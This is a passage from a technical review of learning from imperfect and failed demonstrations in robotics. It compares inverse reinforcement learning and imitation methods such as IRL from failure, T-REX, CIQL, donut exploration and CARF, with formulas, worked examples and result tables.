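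Earlier work in this style, such as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), used imperfect demonstrators to narrow down the rewards but still required one optimal expert. Kim and colleagues don't require an optimal expert. They mainly assume that the bounds are true, meaning that the bounds don't rule out any of the rewards the method is trying to find. Each new demonstrator can then only shrink the set of possible rewards, without removing a correct one.

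Kim and colleagues prove two limits on the loss, which is how badly the true optimal policy can score under any reward that remains. In the first, the loss is small if some weighted average of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behavior and the average of their bounds is small. The second applies even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. Some demonstrator's bound must rule out each reward that would give the optimal policy a loss of more than $\delta$. A true bound can do this only if it is within $\delta$ of that demonstrator's actual shortfall under some correct reward. If the demonstrators also cover enough of the task between them, the loss is at most $\delta$.

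The remaining set of rewards can still be large. In the choice at the cups, the reward is $x$ for steering around them and $1-x$ for hitting them. An operator who hits them 2% of the time loses $0.02(2x-1)$ when steering around is better. This loss can be as large as 0.02, so 0.02 is the smallest bound that is certain to hold. When hitting the cups is better, the loss is $0.98(1-2x)$, and the bound rules out every $x$ below 0.49, which leaves the range from 0.49 to 1.

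This correctly removes almost every reward that favors hitting the cups, but it keeps every reward that favors steering around them, from indifference at 0.5 to the strongest possible preference at 1. The method avoids the Boltzmann model's mistake of inferring a small gap, but it does not show how large the gap is. Kim and colleagues note that a constant reward, under which every policy is equally good, always remains in the set.

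A bound that is too strict brings back the original problem. If someone sets it at 0.01 for the same operator, it rules out every $x$ above 0.75. Those are the rewards under which hitting the cups is worst, so the inferred reward again has to treat a disaster as only moderately bad.

Kim and colleagues choose the reward from the set that most favors the average demonstrator over a poor baseline policy, such as acting at random. In the cup example, this always gives $x = 1$, the largest gap allowed, even if the operator barely minds breaking a cup. They also suggest adding known performance differences between demonstrators as further constraints.

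### Tests without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts or detours. In one version, each demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew only one portal, so all of them performed poorly, but together they covered all the portals. The baseline was maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method based on the Boltzmann model. The table shows how far the policy that is optimal under the learned reward falls short, where 0 is best.

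| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, all 20 | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing skill | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The result in the second row is more impressive because no demonstrator came close to optimal behavior. Maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved there. At any given portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators took the wrong action, and a method that explains the pooled choices will tend to treat the common action as the preferred one.

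Kim and colleagues also prove that giving poor demonstrators a lower precision doesn't always prevent this. Suppose that, in a single choice between two actions, one good demonstrator has a precision of 5 and each bad one, who always chooses wrongly, has a precision of 0.1. By their formula, 95 bad demonstrators are enough to make the inferred reward favor the wrong action by at least 0.5. The feasible-set method ignores the bad demonstrators in this case, because their declared bound of 1 rules out no rewards. But someone has to declare that they may be that bad, which in effect marks the demonstrators, though not their individual errors.

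They also trained a small language model to score sequences of arithmetic tool calls. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote a placeholder whenever another was needed. With all five demonstrators, the learned model scored the correct sequence above one with a single wrong tool in 75% of cases. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32% across the different numbers of demonstrators, worse than guessing. The comparison probably favors the new method, because its baseline policy wrote the same placeholder for every call, which gave it examples of errors.

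In both experiments, the demonstrators erred because they didn't know something, and they erred the same way every time. An operator who slips occasionally is a simpler case in one respect, because the correct action is still the most common one. The bound is hard to choose, though, because it depends on how often the operator slips and how much reward each slip loses, and that loss is part of what IRL is supposed to infer. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. In their own experiments, they used 0.1 for every demonstrator.

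### Bounding the total damage

Another guarantee depends on the total size of the errors and doesn't require a bound for each person. In *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with $O(d)$ Regret* (2026), a learner recommends an action in each round, then observes the expert's action and updates its estimate of the expert's $d$ preference weights. A round counts as corrupted if the expert's action is worse, by the expert's own criterion, than the learner's recommendation. Let $C$ be the sum of these shortfalls. The learner's total loss over the uncorrupted rounds is at most on the order of $d + C$, regardless of the number of rounds or where the errors occur.

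This result is strong for a short burst of errors, because the damage stays fixed while the learner keeps collecting good data. It is weaker when errors continue at a steady rate. If the expert falls short by 0.5 in 2% of rounds, $C$ grows by 0.01 per round on average, and the bound on the average loss never falls to zero. The result also concerns only the quality of the recommendations, so a learner could recommend steering around the cups every time while knowing little about how much the expert minds breaking them.

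## Inferring a reward from marked successes and failures

Without marked errors, an IRL method has to infer from the actions alone whether an operator meant to hit the cups. Labeling each run as a success or failure adds evidence about which results the operator was trying to avoid. Successful runs provide little of that evidence because they seldom go near a bad result. Lee, Choi and Oh (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, point out that most IRL methods lack information about low-reward regions, and they use demonstrations of what not to do to provide it.

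### Matching features

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known task features, $R = w^\top \phi$. A policy's *feature expectation* $\mu_\pi$ is how much of each feature it accumulates in an average run, so its expected return is $w^\top \mu_\pi$. A policy that matches the operator's feature expectation therefore has the same expected return as the operator, whatever the weights are.

Many policies can match. *Maximum causal entropy IRL* chooses the most random of them, as measured by

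$$H(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\Big],$$

so that the policy has no preferences beyond those it needs for the match. The search adjusts the weights in small steps of size $\eta$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(\mu_{\text{demo}} - \mu_\pi).$$

If the policy hits the table more often than the operator did, the weight on hitting the table falls, and the policy then hits it less often. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that algorithms in this family, unlike Bayesian IRL, have scaled to high-dimensional problems, such as learning rewards in grid worlds from pixels.

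### Moving away from the failed runs

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure*, add failed runs to this method. In the form that Osa and colleagues give, IRL from failure (IRLF) solves

$$\max_{\pi,\,w_F,\,z}\; H(\pi) + w_F^\top z - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w_F\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu_\pi = \mu_{\text{success}},\;\; \mu_\pi - \mu_{\text{fail}} = z.$$

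The first constraint is ordinary feature matching. The second defines $z$ as the gap between the policy's features and those of the failed runs, and the term $w_F^\top z$ favors a large gap. The best failure weights are $w_F = z/\lambda$, so a feature's weight is positive if the policy shows it more often than the failed runs do and negative if less often. The learned reward adds these failure weights to the weights from the successful runs.

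Failed runs usually share much of their behavior with successful ones. Suppose the two features in the block task are whether the gripper reaches the block and whether the arm hits the table. Most failed runs reach the block too.

| | Reaches the block | Hits the table |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 95% | 5% |
| Failed runs | 85% | 75% |
| Untrained policy | 50% | 50% |
| Failure weight for the untrained policy ($\lambda = 0.5$) | −0.7 | −0.5 |
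| Failure weight once the policy matches the successes | +0.2 | −1.4 |

Once the policy matches the successful runs, the failure weights are sensible. They strongly discourage hitting the table and barely affect reaching, since successful and failed runs both reach the block. At the start, though, they discourage reaching even more than hitting the table, because the untrained policy reaches the block less often than the failed runs do. This is a good reason to use the schedule that Osa and colleagues describe, in which $\lambda$ starts high and gradually falls to a threshold, so that the search finds good weights for the successful runs before the failed runs have much influence.

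Shiarlis and colleagues describe their formulation as convex, which means that a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Requiring a minimum distance from the failed runs would not be convex. If the failed runs hit the table 75% of the time, the requirement might allow policies that hit it in 95% and 55% of runs, but a policy halfway between them would match the failed runs exactly. IRLF avoids this with a term that is linear in $z$ for any fixed $w_F$. However, substituting the best $w_F$ turns the failure part of the objective into $\lVert z\rVert^2/2\lambda$, which grows with distance in either direction. For a single yes-or-no feature, without the matching constraint, the entropy outweighs this curvature only if $\lambda$ is at least 0.25. The printed program therefore seems to need either a large enough $\lambda$ or help from the matching constraint to be convex.

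The matching constraint can also cancel the effect of the failed runs. If both kinds of run start from the same positions and the method compares them on the same features, exact matching fixes $z$, so the failure term is constant and the final policy is the same as it would be without failed runs. In the example, a policy that settles the two features independently needs total weights of 2.94 and −2.94 to match the successes. The failure weights contribute 0.2 and −1.4, and the success weights make up the rest. Failed runs can change the result if they start somewhere else, such as the far edge of the table, or if the search stops before the match is exact.

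In tests on simulated and real-robot data, Shiarlis and colleagues found that IRLF converged faster and generalized better than maximum causal entropy IRL, especially when there were few successful demonstrations. Faster convergence would be expected from the algebra, because the search has less left to find when the failure weights already point in the right direction. IRLF presumably generalized better because the failed runs covered situations that the few successful ones didn't.

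IRLF needs a label on every run. It also assumes that the reward is linear in known features, as Brown, Goo and colleagues note in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). If nobody lists hitting the table as a feature, the robot can't learn to avoid it from the failed runs. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a version of IRLF with a deep neural network for the reward, which loosens the assumption about the reward.

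### Failed grasps as half-spaces

Xie, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also learn the features with a neural network. Their demonstrators used virtual-reality controllers to make a simulated robot grasp a cuboid or a mug. The failed attempts mostly followed the same route as the successful ones until the last few steps, when the fingers touched the object slightly away from a stable grip.

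Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the features expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$, so that the action's value is $w^\top\mu(s,a)$. If the recorded action is the best one available, then

$$w^\top\big(\mu(s,a)-\mu(s,a')\big) \ge 0$$

for every alternative $a'$. Each inequality divides the space of possible weights in two and keeps one side, called a half-space. The successful runs give one collection of half-spaces and the failed runs another. The method also works out the half-spaces for what the current policy would do in the same states. A reward becomes more probable if its policy's half-spaces point the same way as those of the successful runs and a different way from those of the failed ones.

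For example, suppose the two features are a centered grip and closed fingers. Closing at the edge of the block leads to (0.2, 1), and realigning first leads to (0.9, 1). The failed run closed at the edge, which is the best choice only if $w^\top(-0.7, 0) \ge 0$, meaning the operator puts no positive value on a centered grip. A policy that realigns gives the opposite vector, so its half-space is as different as possible from the failed run's. The method treats this dissimilarity as a preference, and a separate term favors rewards that give high value to the recorded actions in all runs, including failed ones. Approaching the object can therefore keep its value even though failed runs contain it.

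Xie and colleagues collected 87 successful and 33 failed grasps of the cuboid, and 76 successful and 44 failed grasps of the mug. With two successes for every failure, the better of their two versions had a reward error of 0.72% for the cuboid and 2.44% for the mug. Maximum entropy IRL, which trained on the successes alone, had errors of 3.99% and 5.77%. The researchers built the "true" reward from the successful demonstrations, so these errors don't directly measure the operators' intent. That reward was highest in the region spanned by the final frames of those runs, lower in the region spanned by their other frames, and negative elsewhere. A method that learned to stay close to the successful runs would do well on this test even if it hadn't learned what the operators cared about.

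### Ranking successes above failures

The method of Brown and colleagues, T-REX, needs neither a list of features nor the demonstrator's actions. It trains a neural network to predict a reward $\hat r(s)$ for each state, so that better runs get higher totals. With $\hat J(\tau)$ for the total over a run, each pair of a better run $\tau^+$ and a worse run $\tau^-$ adds the loss

$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat J(\tau^+)}}{e^{\hat J(\tau^+)}+e^{\hat J(\tau^-)}}.$$

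A policy then learns by reinforcement learning on the predicted reward.

One way to use outcome labels is to rank every success above every failure. If the network predicts a total reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the predicted probability that the success ranks higher is 0.73. Training then raises the reward of every state in the success and lowers the reward of every state in the failure, each with a weight of 0.27 (1 − 0.73). States that appear equally often in both, such as those in the reach, get no net change, while the reward falls for states that appear only in failures, such as the arm against the table.

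Brown and colleagues note that any ranked pair rules out the all-zero reward, which fits any behavior in ordinary IRL. But if failed runs are longer than successful ones, a reward of −1 per step fits the ranking perfectly but gives the learner no information about grasping. For example, a 500-step timeout scores −500, below the −150 of a 150-step success.

T-REX trains on pairs of excerpts of equal length, which removes this shortcut. Brown and colleagues introduced the excerpts mainly to get more training pairs from a few demonstrations, and they acknowledge that this makes the labels noisy. In a 100-step run that goes wrong at step 80, 30 of the 51 possible 50-step excerpts end before the error, but all 30 are labeled worse than an excerpt from a successful run. *Learning Better Rewards by Understanding Failure Over Time* describes a related problem with *trap states*, from which the agent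 can no longer succeed. Environments rarely label these states, so a failed run doesn't show when success became impossible.

On Atari games and simulated walking and running tasks, policies trained with T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. For the walking and running tasks, the demonstrations came from an agent saved at many points in its training, and the researchers ranked them by true return, so the ranking had many levels. Success and failure labels give only two levels. They can show that lifting the block is better than dropping it, but not that a gentle lift is better than a rough one. T-REX would probably have less to extrapolate from with these labels.

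### Scoring each movement by its direction

All of these methods start from labels on whole runs. Bu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning*, instead compute a confidence score for every step, and then compare two ways of using the low scores. Their method, CIQL, assumes that the robot should move in a straight line to a target whose position is known. For each step, it measures the angle $\theta$ between the gripper's movement and the line to the target. With $\tilde s_t$ for the gripper's position and $o$ for the target's,

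$$\theta = \arccos\!\left(\frac{(o-\tilde s_t)\cdot(\tilde s_{t+1}-\tilde s_t)}{\lVert o-\tilde s_t\rVert\,\lVert \tilde s_{t+1}-\tilde s_t\rVert}\right).$$

The user sets a *noise angle* $\theta_n$, and any movement at a wider angle counts as noise, with a score of 0. Below it, the score is

$$c(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,k(\theta/\theta_n - 1/2)}},$$

where $k$ controls how sharply it falls. With $\theta_n = 60°$ and $k = 9.2$, a movement straight at the target scores 0.99. A movement 15° off scores 0.91, one 30° off scores 0.5, and one 45° off scores 0.09.

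The score doesn't apply to closing the gripper, which may take only one or two steps of a run. Those steps are essential, so Bu and colleagues give them a confidence between 1 and 2. (A value above 1 can't be a probability, so here it is simply an extra weight.)

In the earlier example of a missed grasp, CIQL would give the empty gripper's upward movement a score of 0 and its return a score near 1, so it would locate the start of the correction without anyone marking it. But if the fingers are pressed against the side of the block, backing away is a necessary part of the correction, and CIQL would also score those steps 0.

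### Filtering and penalizing

CIQL builds on inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn), in which a single function $Q$ determines both the policy and the reward. The reward for a step is its value minus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[V(s')].$$

The policy practices in a simulator as it learns. Let $p$ be the distribution of demonstrated steps and $p_\pi$ the distribution of the policy's own. IQ-Learn looks for the reward that maximizes, and the policy that minimizes,

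$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[r - \tfrac12 r^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}[r] - H(\pi).$$

The first term pulls the reward of demonstrated steps toward 1, and the second lowers the reward of steps that the policy takes. The policy can then earn more reward only by behaving more like the demonstrations, including their errors.

The filtering variant, CIQL-E, uses the familiar reweighting identity to match only the good part of the demonstrations. It multiplies the first term by $c/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the average confidence:

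$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\frac{c}{\alpha}\big(r - \tfrac12 r^2\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}[r] - H(\pi).$$

A noisy demonstrated step has $c = 0$, so its contribution to the first term is zero whatever its reward is.

The penalizing variant, CIQL-A, follows IC-GAIL and mixes the bad part of the demonstrations into the policy's side. Subtracting the reward of that bad part gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[r - \tfrac12 r^2 - (1-c)\,r\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}[r] - H(\pi),$$

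and the expression in the first brackets simplifies to $c\,r - \tfrac12 r^2$. For a noisy step it is $-\tfrac12 r^2$, which is never positive.

Solving for the best reward of a single step gives

$$r_E = 1 - \frac{\alpha\,p_\pi}{c\,p}, \qquad r_A = c - \frac{\alpha\,p_\pi}{p}.$$

(Bu and colleagues print both at twice this size, which doesn't affect the signs.) When $c = 0$, $r_E$ is undefined because its formula divides by zero, while $r_A$ is $-\alpha p_\pi/p$, a negative reward for any noisy step the policy takes. Bu and colleagues conclude that CIQL-E filters noise, while CIQL-A also teaches the robot how not to behave.

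By these formulas, the filtering variant, CIQL-E, gives a more negative reward to a learner that copies noise than the penalizing variant, CIQL-A, does. Whenever $c$ is above 0, $r_A = c\,r_E$, so the two rewards have the same sign. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the policy takes a step with confidence 0.1 as often as the demonstrators did. CIQL-A gives that step a reward of −0.4, and CIQL-E gives it −4. Even at $c = 0$, the second term of CIQL-E lowers the reward of any noisy step the policy takes, and nothing in the demonstrations limits how far the reward falls.

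CIQL-E and CIQL-A differ on demonstrated steps that the policy rarely takes. In CIQL-E, the demonstrations pull each step's reward toward 1, but less strongly when its confidence score is low. In CIQL-A, they pull the reward toward the confidence score itself. A messy step with a score of 0.1 can therefore end up with a reward near 1 under CIQL-E and near 0.1 under CIQL-A. When a step's score is exactly 0, CIQL-E gives the network no target from the demonstrations, so the step's reward depends on how the network generalizes from other steps.

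### Tests on human runs

Bu and colleagues recorded people steering a simulated robot arm with a haptic device to grasp an object. Each run could last up to 25 seconds, or 500 steps. They sorted the runs by length into three groups of 30. The "better" runs took 100 to 150 steps, the "worse" ones took 200 to 400, and the "failed" ones ran out of time.

The table shows success rates with a noise angle of 60°, averaged over 10 random seeds with 100 trials each. Each set apparently holds 30 runs in total, so the 30 runs in "better and failed" are a mix of the two kinds. The filter-only version drops every step beyond the noise angle and treats the rest equally.

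| Training runs | IQ-Learn | Filter only | CIQL-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 66.9% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Worse | 38.1% | 51.5% | 71.9% |
| Better and worse | 27.7% | 51.4% | 91.9% |
| Better and failed | 57.0% | 78.3% | 84.1% |
| Worse and failed | 32.4% | 62.5% | 65.9% |

CIQL-A made good use of poor runs. It succeeded almost as often with better and failed runs as with better runs alone, and most often with better and worse runs. Across all eight combinations tested, it raised the success rate over IQ-Learn's by an average of 40.3 percentage points, compared with 30.1 for CIQL-E and 26.8 for the filter-only version.

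The results with failed runs are weaker evidence for penalizing than these averages suggest. On better and failed runs, CIQL-A gained 27.1 points over IQ-Learn, but dropping the noisy steps alone gained 21.3, so the confidence scores and the penalty together added only 5.8. The gap between CIQL-A and dropping the noisy steps was 3.4 points on worse and failed runs, and almost zero on better runs alone. It was largest, at 40.5 points, on better and worse runs, where every demonstration had succeeded. CIQL-E scored 82.2% there, so most of that gap came from weighting the remaining steps by confidence, and only 9.7 points came from the change to CIQL-A.

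More data didn't always help. When the training data mixed all three kinds of run, the filter-only version's success rate fell from 87.8% with 60 runs to 64.2% with 90, while CIQL-A's fell only from 94.0% to 90.3%. Bu and colleagues suggest that the noise angle or the confidence function was wrong for the larger set.

### Does penalizing fit intent better?

Bu and colleagues argue that penalizing noise is closer to what the demonstrators intended. To support this, they tested the learned rewards by comparing each demonstration's total discounted reward with its length, because shorter runs are usually better. The correlation was −0.92 for CIQL-A, so shorter runs generally got higher totals. For CIQL-E, it was 0.46, so longer runs tended to get higher totals.

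A reward can pass this test without containing any information about the task. For three runs of 125, 300 and 500 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of −1 for every step gives a correlation of −0.91, and a reward of +1 gives 0.91. The correlation mostly shows whether the extra steps in long runs earn negative or positive rewards. That reveals a weakness of CIQL-E, since a reward that favors wandering is plainly wrong. But CIQL-A's −0.92 is little evidence that its reward captures anything more than speed.

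The researchers had asked the demonstrators to finish quickly, so speed was part of the intent here. In tasks that require care, speed would be a poor proxy for the same reason that filtering by length is risky. Direct movements also raise the confidence score and shorten runs, so the test isn't independent of the method's starting assumption.

Contact with the table is a better test, because the demonstrators were told to avoid it and the confidence score doesn't include it. In 100 trials, the CIQL-E policy touched the table 17 times and the CIQL-A policy 8 times. This favors penalizing, although counts this small could differ by chance. The CIQL-A policy also finished sooner, in 178 seconds in total against 255, so it had less time to touch the table. Per 100 seconds, it touched the table 4.5 times, against 6.7 for CIQL-E. Bu and colleagues comment that the robot doesn't seem to have learned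 to avoid the table.

The two variants also differ in more than how they treat noise. They give different rewards to steps with intermediate scores, which are neither clearly good nor clearly noise. A cleaner experiment would score every step 0 or 1 before running both variants, so that only the rewards for noisy steps differed.

Penalizing steps is riskier than filtering them out when the scores are wrong. Success was highest with noise angles between 20° and 60°. At 10°, some good steps counted as noise, which hurt CIQL-A in particular. For example, a movement of 10 mm toward the target with 2 mm of sideways drift is 11° off. Filtering out such a step loses a useful example, though other runs may supply a similar one. Penalizing it lowers the reward for the correct movement whenever the policy tries it.

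An obstacle would cause the same problem at any reasonable noise angle. If the operator must go around a stack of cups, the first part of the detour points away from the block, and CIQL would treat it as noise. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to set the angle for such tasks. The method saves people from scoring steps only because its designers have already specified the target and the right path to it. If these can be specified for the whole task, a short program could guide the arm without demonstrations, so the method is more useful when they can be specified for only one stage.

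The researchers tested that case with block stacking. They scored only the straight approach to the first block and gave all other movements a confidence of 1. Over five seeds, IQ-Learn grasped the block in 32.9% of trials, the filter-only version in 52.8%, CIQL-E in 57.8% and CIQL-A in 66.2%. CIQL-A completed the whole task in only 7.5% of trials, CIQL-E in 6.2% and IQ-Learn in 1.5%. The difference between CIQL-A and CIQL-E in completing the task is well within the spread of the results.

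## Training a policy to avoid what failed demonstrations did

Failed runs can also be used to train a policy directly, without first inferring a reward. *Donut as I do* (Grollman and Billard, 2011) deals with demonstrations in which the person fails at the task, so the recording is an example of what not to do. The robot stays near what the person did but avoids repeating it.

### Exploring around failed attempts

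*Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (Grollman and Billard, 2011) states the method's two assumptions: the person is attempting the task and tries to correct for earlier failures. If both hold, the parts of the movement that are similar across all attempts are probably right. Where the attempts differ, all of them are probably wrong, but their spread suggests which values are worth trying.

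Ordinary behavioral cloning would average the failed attempts. Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, note that this makes sense only if the attempts lie evenly around the solution, which is a very strong assumption when all of them failed. If one throw lands 10 cm short of a basket and another lands 10 cm past it, the average may well go in, but if both land short, so will their average. Their method assumes only that the solution is somewhere near the attempts.

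For each position of the arm, the method fits a distribution to the velocities in the attempts. A normal distribution is highest at its mean $\mu$, so the method replaces it with one that has a hole there. For a single joint at the highest level of exploration, this "donut" distribution is

$$D(v) = 2\,\mathcal{N}(v;\mu,s^2) - \mathcal{N}(v;\mu,s^2/4),$$

where $s$ is proportional to the spread of the attempts. Subtracting the narrower curve leaves a density of zero at the mean and a peak about $0.96s$ to either side. Where the attempts agree closely, the hole closes and the robot copies them. (It therefore also copies any error that all the attempts share.) If the robot fails, the method adds that trial to the data and tries again.

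The researchers tested this by having a robot flip a foam block onto its end by hitting it from below, and launch a ball into a basket with a catapult. Each test started from two failed attempts in which a person moved the robot's arm by hand. The robot first succeeded after an average of 4.2 trials with the block and 6.7 with the ball, while people needed 5.2 and 3.5. Giving the method a score for each trial didn't help; it then took 4.3 and 7.7 trials. PoWER, a reinforcement learning method that used the same scores, took 4.6 and 11.0, and its results varied much more. The ball results come from only three sets of attempts.

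Each of these tasks used a single joint. The method did much worse in simulated tests with up to four settings, such as the position of a golf ball and the speed and angle of the stroke. In the harder tests, only one combination of settings was correct. Avoiding all the failures generally didn't beat a simple search near the person's last attempt. For one person's data, avoiding the failures took about 274,000 trials, searching near the last attempt took 65,000, and treating the failures as ordinary examples took 13,000.

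A failure rules out very little when there are many settings. Avoiding a tenth of the range of one setting removes 10% of the options, but avoiding a tenth of the range in each of four settings removes only 0.01%. Grollman and Billard also point out that a cluster of failures is ambiguous, because the demonstrator may have believed that success was close or may have explored that area thoroughly and found nothing.

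### Why a penalty needs a limit

Most projects have successful runs too, so a policy can learn what to do from those and what to avoid from the failures. The obvious way to combine them is to subtract the loss on failed runs from the loss on successful ones:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[\ell] - w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failure}}[\ell].$$

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CARF*, warn that training can lower such a loss indefinitely, simply by making the policy's predictions on the failures worse and worse. Suppose the successful runs contain a command of 1 mm forward and the failed runs contain 20 mm backward in the same state. Under squared error, the loss for an output of $\theta$ is $(\theta-1)^2 - w(\theta+20)^2$. For $w$ below 1, it is lowest at

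$$\theta = \frac{1+20w}{1-w}.$$

With $w = 0.1$ the policy moves 3.3 mm forward, and with $w = 0.5$ it moves 22 mm, far past the command that worked. At $w = 1$ or more, the loss has no minimum. In a state that only failed runs reach, the loss has no term that keeps the policy near a successful command, so it can decrease without limit even when $w$ is tiny.

A limit on the penalty solves this:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[\ell] + w\max\big(0,\; c - \mathbb{E}_{\text{failure}}[\ell]\big).$$

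The second term pushes the policy away from the failures only until their loss reaches $c$. In the example, an output of 1 mm has a squared error of 441 on the failed command, so if $c$ is below 441, the policy can converge to exactly 1 mm.

A limit does not fix a penalty that applies to the wrong steps. In the earlier example of a run that ends in a botched grasp, the operator made 79 good moves first. If 50 successful and 50 failed runs share that approach and $w$ is 1, an unlimited penalty exactly cancels what the successes teach about it. If failures outnumber successes and every step counts equally, the policy learns to avoid a correct approach. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, makes the same objection to methods that treat every step of a failed run as equally undesirable. (The confidence scores in CIQL addressed this by penalizing individual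 steps through the reward.)

### Separating successes and failures inside the network

One approach uses failed runs without penalizing any actions. Miyamoto and colleagues found that adding 50 failed runs to 50 successful ones barely improved a policy trained by ordinary behavior cloning. They then tried giving the network an input that identified the run each example came from.

Their network is a transformer that predicts the next 100 commands from camera images and the arm's position. Each training run gets its own small table of adjustable numbers, which alters the network's *attention*, meaning how strongly it weighs different parts of its input. The training loss is

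$$L = L_{\text{clone}} - \lambda\,D(A^+, A^-).$$

$A^+$ is the attention pattern with the run's own table, $A^-$ is the pattern with a table from a run with the opposite outcome, and $D$ measures the difference between them. The network still learns to reproduce failed actions, but only when given a failed run's table. At the start of a new trial, the method uses the table from the successful run whose first image looks most similar to the new trial's.

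The subtracted term has the same weakness as an unlimited penalty, because $D$ can grow indefinitely. The researchers kept $\lambda$ small so that the term wouldn't dominate training.

The method lifted the cube in 77.8% of trials, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary clone on the same data. The tables alone raised success to 74.2% when the network trained only on successes, so 2.6 points of the gain did not come from using failures. The remaining 3.6 points are about as large as the variation between the five training runs.

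The more useful result may be about which failures to keep. After training the network, the researchers scored each failed run by how much its attention pattern changed when they swapped in tables from successful runs. A small change suggests a near miss. They then retrained the network on the 50 successes plus 10 failures.

| Failures added | Ordinary clone | With attention tables |
|---|---|---|
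| 10 closest to success | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| 10 from the middle | 76.0% | 78.6% |
| 10 furthest from success | 70.4% | 71.8% |
| 10 chosen at random | 72.8% | 75.8% |

Miyamoto and colleagues argue that near misses help because they isolate the small differences that decide the outcome. The table supports a weaker claim, that the most unusual failures are not worth adding. Adding the ten closest failures was not clearly better than adding the middle ten, and for the ordinary clone it was slightly worse. These results all come from one simulated task.

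### Attraction and repulsion in CARF

Zhao and colleagues warn that a segment of a failed run can look almost exactly like one from a successful run and still contain the error that ruins the run, so a method that reuses segments based on this similarity may copy the error. Their method, CARF, divides failed runs into segments to imitate, avoid or ignore.

The division depends on a network that estimates progress, trained with labels from successful runs. A script cuts these runs into subtasks wherever the gripper opens or closes. With two subtasks, the label stays at 0 until the last 30 steps of the first subtask, then climbs faster and faster to 0.5, and does the same from 0.5 to 1 in the second. To show the network what failure looks like, the researchers also alter the gripper's state at random steps and set the label to 0 from then on.

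Zhao and colleagues then apply this network to real failed runs, split into chunks of 16 actions. A chunk's score is the estimated progress at its last action minus the estimated progress at its first. The policy learns to imitate chunks with high scores and avoid those with low scores. Chunks with scores in between are left out of its training.

The policy itself uses *flow matching*, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns the direction that leads from random noise to a recorded sequence of actions. Its error in predicting that direction gives three losses, one each for successful runs, good chunks of failed runs and bad chunks:

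$$L = L_{\text{success}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{good}} + 0.01\max\big(0,\; \bar L_{\text{good}} - L_{\text{bad}}\big).$$

The bar means that training treats this copy of $L_{\text{good}}$ as a fixed number, so the policy can't satisfy the last term by getting worse at the good chunks. If $L_{\text{good}}$ is 0.10 and $L_{\text{bad}}$ is 0.04, the policy moves away from the bad chunks until their loss rises to 0.10.

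This avoidance is mild, because once the push stops, the policy may still fit the bad chunks as well as it fits the good ones from failed runs. The losses are also averages. If nine bad chunks have a loss of 0.02 and one has 0.92, the average is 0.11, which is enough to end the push even though the policy still reproduces nine of them closely.

The tests covered three simulated tasks, with 100 trials each, and two on a real robot, with 20 trials each. The training sets had 50 to 200 successes and 26 to 110 failures.

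| Task | Successes only | All runs, cloned | CARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block (simulated) | 38% | 32% | 48% |
| Put groceries in a cupboard (simulated) | 23% | 20% | 28% |
| Put an item in a drawer (simulated) | 62% | 53% | 69% |
| Hang a mug (real) | 50% | 35% | 85% |
| Cooking sequence (real) | 55% | 45% | 70% |

CARF came first in all five, and plain cloning of all the demonstrations did worse than cloning only the successful ones. Each gain in simulation is small enough to be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain gains in all five.

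To separate the effects of imitation and avoidance, the researchers removed each in turn on three of the tasks.

| Task | Successes only | Plus good chunks | Plus avoiding bad chunks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 38% | 39% | 43% | 48% |
| Put groceries in a cupboard | 23% | 21% | 26% | 28% |
| Hang a mug | 50% | 70% | 60% | 85% |

Avoidance added 9, 7 and 15 points to a method that already reuses the good parts of failed runs, as shown by the difference between the second and last columns of results. The 15-point gain represents only three trials out of 20.

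The good chunks helped mainly with the mug, where operators stopped recording as soon as they recognized a mistake they couldn't fix, so most of each failed run was sound. The simulated failures came from disturbing successful runs, which then continued after the error. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these later movements make the scorer less reliable, because the robot may perform a correct motion with nothing in its gripper.

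CARF might also train the policy to avoid the first steps of a good correction, because an operator who misses a block and backs away to try again briefly makes negative progress. The scorer has no examples of recovery to learn from, because in its artificial failures progress never rises again after the error. The method is also limited because it splits tasks at gripper movements, which suits grasping better than wiping or polishing, and because its thresholds depend on the number of subtasks.

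### Looking for the decision that mattered

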